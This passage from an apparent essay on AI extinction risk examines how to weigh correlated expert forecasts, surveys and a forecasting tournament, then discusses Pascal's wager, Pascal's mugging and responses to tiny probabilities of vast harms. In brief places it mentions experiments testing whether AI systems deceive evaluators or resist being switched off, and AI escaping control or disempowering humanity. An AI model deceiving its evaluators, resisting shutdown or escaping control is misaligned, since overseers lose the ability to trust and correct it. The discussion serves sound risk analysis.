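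Experts who agree should also give their reasons, so that outsiders can see whether they agree about the same thing and whether their arguments share a weak premise. In 2023 many AI researchers and company leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. One person could have signed because they feared power-seeking machines, and another because they feared engineered viruses. The statement is good evidence that respected people are worried, but it contains no argument for outsiders to check. The biologists who warned about mirror life, by contrast, published their reasoning in a long technical report.

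### Why a thousand experts can count as five

Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated opinions are worth. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely the errors spread, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the error in their average is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

For independent experts *r* is zero, and the variance is σ² ÷ n. So the correlated group does as well as a smaller group of independent experts, whose number is:

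n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of 1,000 experts have a correlation (r) of 0.2, the experts count as only about five independent ones (1,000 ÷ 200.8). Ten such experts are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and adding more can't raise the figure above 1/r, which is five. Averaging cancels the mistakes experts make separately but not those they share, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook or were impressed by the same essay.

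Another thousand experts of the same kind would therefore add almost nothing. But ten people from a different tradition, whose errors were unrelated to the first group's, would raise the total from five to about 8.6.

The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure how correlated the errors are in forecasts of human extinction, because that requires knowing the right answer. But there are sometimes signs of correlation. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the most pessimistic answers, of 60–80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same university. They may have reached their views separately, but it would be rash to treat their answers as independent.

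### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods, and the other 89 were mostly specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them, and they could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so on those questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to converge on good predictions.

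The AI experts and superforecasters did not converge on how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Each group was also divided internally. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculated that the middle 90% of estimates from both groups combined ran from about one in a million to 37%.

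Few participants changed their minds after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of being proved embarrassingly wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

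In comments on Astral Codex Ten, some participants blamed the discussions. One said that only about a third of his group joined in, and that one member thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another found that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. A biology expert said that on the AI questions "I just went with what everyone else was predicting", so his answers raised the number of forecasts without adding independent evidence.

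Better discussion doesn't seem to resolve the disagreement. In a follow-up, 22 people from the two camps each spent 25 to 100 hours on AI alone and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Much of the gap came from broader differences in how they thought the world works.

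### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked about near-term events, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress that later occurred. The first three rows are standard tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

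| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these were four independent tests, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same general improvement in AI systems contributed to all four results, so correlation is a problem here too. If they count as a single test, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. Either way, the experts seem to have known something about AI that the superforecasters did not.

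This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Faster progress makes Carlsmith's first step, that people can build very capable systems, more likely, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such systems would seek power or whether people could stop them. Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were also almost equally accurate, and neither the individual experts nor the individual superforecasters beat a simple rule of predicting no change.

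The institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views of the long-term risks were all close to zero. Picking the tournament's best forecasters would therefore not have helped anyone identify the right extinction forecast. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

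### Newer estimates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. 2,052 people (10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

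The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, who answer new questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In May and June 2026 the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. A forecaster should give this a higher probability than extinction, because fewer people have to die. The institute described a slow scenario, in which AI by 2030 is just a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The results, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, appear below beside the older ones.

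| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Standing panel's experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
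| Standing panel's experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 version of the AI Impacts question, which asked about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects people to survive under the control of machines could therefore answer 10% while thinking that extinction itself is unlikely. Summaries can easily leave out disempowerment. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, summarised the survey's median as about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

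The way people are asked to give their answer can affect it even more than the definition does. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points to an earlier survey by the institute in which the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% under one wording and one in 15 million under another, a 750,000-fold difference. Experts' answers probably vary less than that, but they aren't consistent either. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* notes that experts in the 2023 survey expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect AI to be able to automate all human labour until 2116. In the next round the dates were 2042 and 2098. If a machine can do every task better and more cheaply than a person, it can presumably do every job, so most respondents can't have been working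 from one consistent picture of the future.

The number 10% also comes up suspiciously often. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton agreed that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by a group at MIT also gave 10%. They were estimating the chance that, without further safeguards, AI would cause a disaster within five years that killed more than a million people or cost over $100 billion, which is far more likely than the death of everyone. Hinton and these experts seem to use 10% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", so their shared number doesn't show that they agree on the size of any one risk.

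### Who answers, and who becomes an expert

In the latest AI Impacts survey, which had a response rate of 10%, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10%. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if all the nonrespondents would have given a lower figure, to about 95%, if they would all have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey can't show where the true share lies between them. People who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. But the researchers who ran the survey think it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences used to select participants.

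Self-selection can have large effects. The organisers of the public event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. People who think the danger is negligible don't usually go to summits on existential security, and in February 2026, 59 people who were going to one gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment this century.

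Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that selection affects expert opinion long before any survey. Many people become AI researchers because they think AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who agree. People who believe a technology is enormously powerful can easily believe it might be enormously destructive. In the smaller community that works on AI safety, they say, a high estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment. They suspect that forecasters lean the same way, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in extinction. The tournament's figures show more overlap with effective altruism among the experts (42% had been to a meetup) than among the superforecasters (9%).

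If people believed in a danger before they joined the field that studies it, their later agreement is weak evidence for the danger, though it isn't evidence against it. Many climate scientists, for example, presumably chose their subject because they were already worried about the climate, but that doesn't change how much the world is warming. An outsider therefore has to look at the experts' arguments and can't just count the experts.

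### Why good forecasters may not help

Trusting whoever has forecast well before might let an outsider ignore the experts' motives, but skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting extinction. A forecaster can also have an excellent record even while greatly exaggerating rare dangers, like Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1% loses about 0.01 points each time it doesn't happen, while one who gives the right probability loses about a millionth of a point. That difference is too small to stand out from ordinary luck on other questions. But a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens loses infinitely many points. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster who is unsure about a rare danger will therefore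 rationally report the high end of the range.

This last step is less damaging than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. She gets the best expected score by answering about 0.5%. That is near the high end, but it is also the average of the two possibilities, so it is what she should believe, and the scoring rule hasn't distorted her answer. Their main point still holds, because if her 1% was an exaggeration, no feasible number of scored forecasts would reveal it.

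Combining many forecasts may not help either. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no reason to expect an average to be accurate when the forecasters could share the same bias. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal on the tournament's short-term questions, so the errors there must have been at least partly independent, but nobody can test whether it also improves accuracy on extinction.

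### A defence of the numbers

One of the tournament's co-authors, who later worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, has replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that everyone makes claims about the future, including people who call a risk "negligible", and that words are vaguer than numbers. When an American intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what common phrases for likelihood meant, their answers varied widely.

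She also argues that many ordinary political risks lack a clear reference class. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet governments still have to judge how likely a conflict is to turn nuclear. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, they had raised it to 70%, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions both ways.

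The Ukraine case shows that numbers can be useful when a question has no obvious precedent. But forecasters could watch troops gathering at a border, and they had many past invasions to compare. She also suggested trusting people who had predicted AI progress well and distrusting those who were repeatedly surprised by it. The tournament results, published after she wrote, give this idea little support, since accuracy on short-term questions was not associated with any particular view of the long-term risks.

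Her better argument is that numbers let people say in advance what would change their minds. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million, and a worried person who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic had given this a 1% chance and now raises her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The worried person had expected such an attack and barely changes their estimate. The two can now see that they disagree about what will happen in the next few years, and they can wait to see who is right.

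The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. If she gives the attack a 1% chance, and catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance after it, then she gives the two together a chance of one in 100,000, which is ten times her figure for catastrophe by any route. After an attack, she could consistently raise her estimate to one in 10,000 at most. The mistake supports the argument, though, because nobody could have found it if she had said only that she was "not very worried" and would become "more concerned".

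This is a good defence of forecasting as a way of thinking, but Narayanan and Kapoor object only to governments using such numbers to justify restrictions. Narayanan even co-wrote the paper that introduced the institute's standing panel, which mostly collects forecasts that people can check.

### Theologians also agree

The floodgates objection can also be raised against relying on expert agreement. Theologians of the same religion often agree about the end of the world. They have studied it for years, know far more about it than outsiders do, and can give reasons at length. If agreement among AI researchers can replace a track record for their warning, it may seem that agreement among theologians can do the same for the Last Judgement.

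Theologians' agreement on a doomsday doctrine is weak evidence for it, partly because knowing what the Book of Revelation says and how people have read it doesn't help predict whether the events it describes will happen. Their agreement can also be explained without assuming the doctrine is true. Believers are more likely to become theologians, and some institutions require theologians to profess the doctrine. Theologians in other religions, who are just as learned, expect something different.

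AI researchers are in a somewhat similar position to theologians. Their proven skill is in building and testing AI systems, and none of them has observed a machine taking over the world. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that forecasters wrote in the tournament and found mostly ordinary speculation. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. They say the forecasters had no special models or evidence that made their hunches better than anyone else's.

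Still, AI researchers can experiment on the thing they are warning about, which no one can do with the Last Judgement. They can test whether a system deceives the people evaluating it or resists being switched off, and outsiders can repeat the experiments. The results are evidence about some of the steps to catastrophe, though they can't show whether catastrophe will follow.

Researchers don't have to believe in AI catastrophe to publish at an AI conference. About half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey put its chance below 10%, and Portfolio reports that 34% of respondents wanted AI to develop faster and 34% wanted it to slow down. In another study, of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This disagreement makes the estimates hard to use, but it also suggests that the field doesn't impose a doctrine.

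Experts' interests are harder to judge. Some researchers warn about the product that funds their salaries, and a few have resigned over their concerns, which is some evidence that they are sincere. Sceptics reply that talk of doom also makes the product sound powerful and may lead to rules that favour large companies. People who work full time on AI safety have a more direct interest, since their jobs depend on others taking the problem seriously.

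AI researchers' agreement deserves more weight than theologians' agreement, mainly on the parts of the question that the researchers can test. They have relevant experiments on whether a powerful system would escape control, but little more evidence than other thoughtful people on whether humanity would then fail to recover, so their agreement on recovery would add little.

### What wide disagreement does to the filter

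One way to handle disagreement is to average the groups' estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. In the follow-up study, the worried group's estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Someone who gives the worried group's figure a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise accepts the sceptics', should arrive at about 2.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the worried group's estimate, even though it gets only a tenth of the weight.

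But averaging alone would admit every doomsday claim. If a listener gives a sect a 1% chance of being right, the sect's certainty that the world will end this century commits her to at least a 1% chance of doom. A group therefore has to show that it has relevant knowledge, and reasons that others can check, before she gives it even a little weight. The sect hasn't shown this, so she can give it a weight so close to zero that its certainty hardly matters. The worried AI experts have partly shown it, so she can't dismiss them in the same way.

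It also matters what the people who disagree believe. Almost every physicist who examined the claim that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth rejected it, so that claim clearly fails the test of expert agreement. There is no such consensus against the AI claim. Even the median superforecaster in 2022 put the chance of AI extinction at about one in 260, a higher risk than most people would accept from a new airliner, though a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero.

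Wide disagreement weakens the AI claim under this filter but doesn't make it fail. Informed people agree enough to justify investigating the danger, and most of the sceptics in these exercises spent many hours investigating it themselves. But expert estimates vary too much to support any particular number, and a government that quotes 10% as the experts' view has chosen one survey and one wording out of several. Expert opinion can't justify a policy that makes sense only if the chance of extinction is above 5%, because experts' estimates fall both above and below that figure.

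More surveys of the same kind are unlikely to settle the matter. The two camps in the follow-up study understood each other's arguments but still disagreed, partly about how far to trust an argument for something that has never happened. The dispute over track records is about the same question, and AI experts have no special authority on it.

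## Tiny probabilities, vast stakes and Pascal's mugging

People who concede that the evidence for a catastrophe is weak sometimes argue that the stakes are still too high to ignore. Expected value seems to support them, since a one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 8,000, and a much smaller chance gives the same figure if more lives are at stake. But this brings back the floodgates objection in a worse form. If extra victims can make up for missing evidence, anyone can get a hearing for a wild claim by raising the number of deaths it predicts. Philosophers have studied the problem mainly through Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, and Pascal's mugging, a modern story about a mugger.

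### From the wager to the mugging

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that someone who can't tell whether God exists should bet that he does. The believer stakes something finite and might gain "an infinity of an infinitely happy life", in the translation that Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, use. The Muslim theologian Al-Ghazālī had made a similar argument centuries earlier. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, sets it out in terms of expected value. Let p be the probability that God exists, and suppose that believers receive infinite happiness if he does and everyone else receives some finite amount:

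Expected value of believing = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (a finite amount) = ∞

Expected value of not believing = a finite amount

The answer is the same for any p above zero, so the bettor only has to admit that God might exist and needs no evidence that he does.

Infinite rewards raise a separate problem, because half of infinity is still infinity. Tossing a coin and believing in God only if it lands heads therefore has the same expected value as simply believing. So does tying one's shoes, since it has some tiny chance of eventually leading to belief. Allowing only finite rewards might avoid these absurdities.

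Eliezer Yudkowsky showed that finite rewards are enough to cause a similar problem. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an enormous number of people. To convey the scale, Yudkowsky describes a smaller number, a tower of exponents 3^(3^(3^…)) containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Writing that number out in full would take far more atoms than the known universe contains, but a few symbols can define it.

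Yudkowsky had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal method that gives a hypothesis a lower probability if it takes a longer computer program to describe. Each extra binary digit in the program halves the probability, so ten more digits make the threat about a thousand times less probable. But those ten digits can multiply the number of victims by far more than a thousand, so the stranger can make the expected loss as large as he likes. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that followed such a rule literally would neglect the whole Earth for a tiny chance of saving the stranger's victims. He had no solution, but he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars.

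Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the story into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back much more money the next day. Pascal doubts that he has it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal values every happy day equally, however many he already has, and doesn't mind taking risks. Pressed for a figure, he puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Losing the wallet would cost him the equivalent of one happy day. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion days, or 10¹⁸, so the expected gain is:

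10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no mistake in this and hands over the wallet.

### Rival gods and rival catastrophes

The best-known reply to the original wager is the many-gods objection. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason in the same way. If there is some chance of a god who saves only Christians, some chance of one who saves only Muslims, and some chance of one who saves only sceptics, then each choice has infinite expected value, and the wager gives no reason to prefer Christianity.

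Duncan thinks this version of the objection proves too much. He imagines two lotteries with infinite happiness as the prize. One pays out in 999,999 cases out of a million and the other in a single case out of a million. Both have infinite expected value, but anyone would choose the first, so probabilities must matter even when the prize is infinite. He therefore replaces infinity with H, a finite number so large that every earthly good is trivial beside it. The advantage of Christian belief over unbelief is then roughly:

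(probability of a god who saves Christians − probability of a god who saves sceptics) × H

This is positive only if the first god is more probable than the second. The wager now requires evidence about which god is more likely, but Pascal designed it for people without such evidence. Duncan argues that these people have no good reason to rank the Christian god higher.

The philosopher Neil Manson made the same objection to a form of the precautionary principle. According to *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004), he found that every version of the principle specifies a kind of damage, how much people must know about the link between an activity and that damage, and a remedy. In the version he called the catastrophe principle, the damage is catastrophic and people need to know only that the link is possible. Manson objected that the remedy might cause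 a catastrophe too.

Jon Elster, who devised the example of television broadcasts that attract aliens, gives a more realistic case in *Pascal and decision theory* (2003). Suppose one plausible model shows global warming killing everyone unless people drastically cut fossil fuel use. In a second plausible model, the cuts cause an economic collapse, leading to nuclear war and a nuclear winter that kills everyone. Someone who looked only at the first model would think no benefit of fossil fuels could justify the risk, but the second model supports the opposite policy just as strongly.

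Like Hansson's test of alternative effects, Manson's objection defeats only warnings that rest on bare possibility. Deciding how much more evidence to require is difficult, and Turner and Hartzell call this the threshold problem. If people must know a great deal about a danger before the precautionary principle applies, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for.

### Many muggers

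Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, extend the many-gods objection to Bostrom's story. In their continuation of the dialogue, a passer-by asks what might happen if Pascal refuses. Some other being might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he kept his wallet. This is outlandish, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's equally outlandish offer. On their view, the mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention to remote possibilities that favour handing over the wallet, while Pascal overlooks those that favour keeping it.

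Hiller and Hasan think people may ignore even an improbable possibility only if an equally probable possibility of equal and opposite value balances it. Driving a car, for example, has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a slighter chance of making it better. These chances don't balance, so the driver has to count the difference, however small.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the mugger's promise tips the balance slightly towards paying. Hiller and Hasan reply that a being who could give away quadrillions of happy days would have little need for the money in a wallet, so by Bayes's theorem the demand for money is evidence against the mugger's having magic powers.

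That is a good reason to distrust the mugger, but it doesn't show that the two sides balance exactly, as they must when the numbers are this large. Suppose paying is more likely than refusing to bring the reward, by a margin of 10⁻³⁰. If the reward is 10⁴⁰ days, paying is worth ten billion expected days. If the margin favors refusing, then refusing is worth that much instead. Yudkowsky had already raised this problem. Infinite rewards can be said to cancel because they are all the same size, whereas finite ones cancel only if their probabilities match. Hiller and Hasan answer, correctly, that Pascal has no reason to give either side a higher total, but that is weaker than knowing that the totals are equal.

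Their reply works best against doomsday claims in which nothing connects the proposed remedy with the danger. If a preacher says the world will end unless his listeners send money, sending it is as likely to cause the end as to prevent it. A claim with even slight evidence for such a connection needs a different answer.

### Putting a limit on value

Bostrom's Pascal gets into trouble partly because he sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be. Economists and philosophers measure how good an outcome is for a decision-maker by its utility, and one response to the mugging is to say that utility is bounded. For example, the utility of x happy days could be:

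B × (1 − e^(−x/B))

For small values of x, this is close to x, so a week is worth about seven times as much as a day. As x grows, the total approaches B but never exceeds it. If B is a million days, even the mugger's best offer is worth less than 10⁻¹⁶ × 1,000,000, or one ten-billionth of a day, which is too little for Pascal to hand over his wallet.

The drawback becomes clear once someone is near the limit. Suppose Pascal is certain of five million happy days, which have a utility of 0.993 B. He can exchange them for a 99% chance of any finite number of happy days he names, with a 1% chance of none. The exchange can't have an expected utility above 0.99 B, so he must refuse, even if he names a trillion trillion days. This may be tolerable for one person, since nobody knows what 14,000 happy years would be like. It is harder to accept if x is the number of lives saved, because once enough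 people had been saved, saving another billion would add almost no utility.

If the limit applies to the total value of the world, the importance of saving a life also depends on how many good lives there have been elsewhere. A government might then have to estimate how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt before deciding how much to spend on preventing a pandemic.

### Ignoring small probabilities

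Another response is to set a de minimis threshold, a probability below which people disregard a risk. With a threshold of one in a trillion, Pascal can refuse the mugger without calculating anything. But any event can be divided into improbable parts. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that if he were about to knock Pascal out, the blow could land at any of quadrillions of slightly different moments, each with a minute probability. Pascal would be foolish to ignore them all. People therefore have to combine the parts before applying the threshold, and they can disagree about which parts belong together.

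Small risks also add up across a population. If eight billion people each ignore an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 will die. A one-in-a-million threshold would also have let physicists dismiss the risk from strangelets, since their upper limit for it was two in a hundred million. Kent thought that limit was far too high to accept.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that rules of this kind conflict with other principles that people want to keep. He considers policymakers who take special precautions against catastrophe but also accept some trade-offs. He says most people support AI research despite the warnings, because it could reduce traffic deaths and improve medical diagnosis. For a precautionary rule to allow any such trade-offs, it seems that policymakers must ignore either small differences in catastrophic risk or catastrophic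 risks below some threshold.

Ignoring small differences in risk leads to circular preferences. Suppose policymakers always choose the safer of two policies if their risks of catastrophe differ by at least one in 1,000, and otherwise let ordinary benefits decide. They compare eleven policies, each riskier than the one before by one in 10,000 but with enough extra benefits to make up for it. They therefore prefer the second policy to the first, the third to the second, and so on up to the eleventh. But the eleventh is riskier than the first by one in 1,000, so they also prefer the first to the eleventh. This violates transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

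A fixed threshold avoids the circle but creates another problem. Suppose a regulator rejects any pesticide policy with more than a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. Ten pesticides each have a risk of one in five million and large benefits, so she approves each of them. Even if the chemicals don't interact, their combined risk is about two in a million, so by the same rule she should reject the package. This violates what Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance, the principle that when the parts of a decision don't affect one another, an option that is at least as good as another in every part should be at least as good overall. Such a rule is impractical, though not strictly contradictory. The regulator could not safely judge each chemical when a farmer applied to use it, and would have to consider at once every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval.

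Stefánsson's proofs don't apply to someone who refuses every trade-off involving catastrophe, a position he finds too implausible to discuss at length. They are also less worrying if the threshold is extremely low, because a billion separate risks of 10⁻¹⁵ add up to only about one in a million. A low threshold can therefore be a useful rule of thumb if somebody also checks the total. Without that check, each AI company could truthfully say that its next system added a negligible risk, while the combined risk from all their systems became large.

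### Doubting larger promises more

Pascal can also lower his probability as the promised reward grows. Early in Bostrom's dialogue, he gives a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would bring him 100 livres and a much lower chance that the mugger would bring him 20,000, but later he forgets to make this adjustment. Baumann (2009) points out that the mugger names the final reward only after Pascal has committed to a probability.

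Hiller and Hasan give an example of how his probabilities could fall. For a promise of x happy days, their Pascal estimates the chance of receiving them as:

1 ÷ (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000))

Multiplying this probability by x always gives less than a millionth of a day, so no single promise is worth the wallet. This approach has some justification besides its convenience. A liar can name a large number as easily as a small one, so naming a large one is no evidence that he can deliver. Robin Hanson has suggested another reason. If one person's choice decides the fate of N others, almost everyone involved is one of the N and not the person choosing. Anyone who thinks they are the one choosing should therefore start with a probability of about 1 in N that they are right, which cancels out the size of the stakes.

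Pascal has guessed that the probability of Hiller and Hasan's mugger promising exactly x days is 1 in 2ˣ, which makes very large promises very unlikely. The mugger gets around this formula by saying his boss has assured him that, for a promise of x days, 2ˣ other muggers will silently promise the same. The two factors cancel, so the total expected value of every possible promise grows without limit, even after Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is crazy. He can escape by choosing a probability that falls even faster, but Hiller and Hasan reject this as ad hoc because he would be choosing it to protect his money.

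A steep enough penalty can also make someone unable to learn from evidence. In Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) of lives for five dollars, and the listener gives the claim a probability of less than one in a googolplex. The stranger then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. The listener should apparently still be certain that the offer is bogus, because no human experience could provide a likelihood ratio anywhere near a googolplex.

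With smaller numbers, the penalty is severe but not absurd. Suppose an astronomer finds an asteroid on course for the Earth, and the lives of 10¹⁶ future people depend on her warning. Robin Hanson's adjustment would give her claim starting odds of about one in 10¹⁶. Sixteen independent observations, each ten times more likely if she is right than if she is wrong, would bring those odds to about even. Good measurements of an orbit can provide evidence that strong. The claim of a preacher who said that the same number of lives depended on him would stay at about one in 10¹⁶ unless he offered evidence beyond his word. This seems the most useful of the responses for doomsday claims, because advocates who raise the stakes must also provide more evidence.

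### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers accept the reasoning behind the mugging because they think the alternatives are worse. Their view, called fanaticism, holds that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite reward is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the certain benefit. Hayden Wilkinson defends this view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022).

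Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why it is hard to avoid favouring tiny chances of enormous payoffs in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which looks like an excellent trade. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous probability, then a thousand, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and dies that night.

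Someone who doesn't want the last ticket must either refuse one of the trades or give up transitivity, the principle that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Refusing a trade means turning down ten times as much life to avoid a 0.1% reduction in the chance of getting it, and people who use bounded utility or a de minimis threshold must do this at some point in the series. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to study remote civilisations before making moral choices, which is the ancient Egypt problem again.

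Fanaticism also has obvious problems. A fanatic who takes one mugger seriously has to consider every other being who might reward or punish the same act. The right choice then depends on tiny differences between probabilities that nobody can estimate, so even if he refuses to hand over his wallet, he could hardly explain why.

All of these responses have drawbacks, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. Most of them still allow a government to refuse to act on unsupported claims of vast harm. Even a fanatic has no clear reason to obey one mugger instead of his rivals. For AI, the important question is whether the case for concern depends on tiny probabilities at all.

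### Does the AI warning need tiny probabilities?

A 1% risk of killing all eight billion people alive means an expected loss of 80 million lives, which would make AI an urgent problem even for someone who cared only about people alive today. If the risk is one in ten billion, the expected loss is 0.8 lives, and other problems would matter more to that person.

At that level the case has to rest on future generations. Bostrom's *Existential Risk* estimates that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives if a billion people lived on it at a time for another billion years. He concludes that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The table shows how much difference those future lives make.

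| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths among 8 billion people | Expected loss if 10¹⁶ future lives count |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 10¹⁵ |
| 1% | 80 million | 10¹⁴ |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| One in ten billion | 0.8 | 1 million |

Someone who relies on the last figure in the table reasons much as Pascal did with the mugger. The estimator can produce almost any total by assuming a larger future population. The figure also depends on the contested view that preventing a future person from existing is as bad as killing someone.

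Most people who warn about AI don't rely on a tiny probability of a vast loss. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work on AI safety, when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct within the next decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. Nobody argued that the chance was one in a sextillion but that the number of future lives made up for it. Probabilities of a few percent are ordinary. About 1% of people have red hair, for example.

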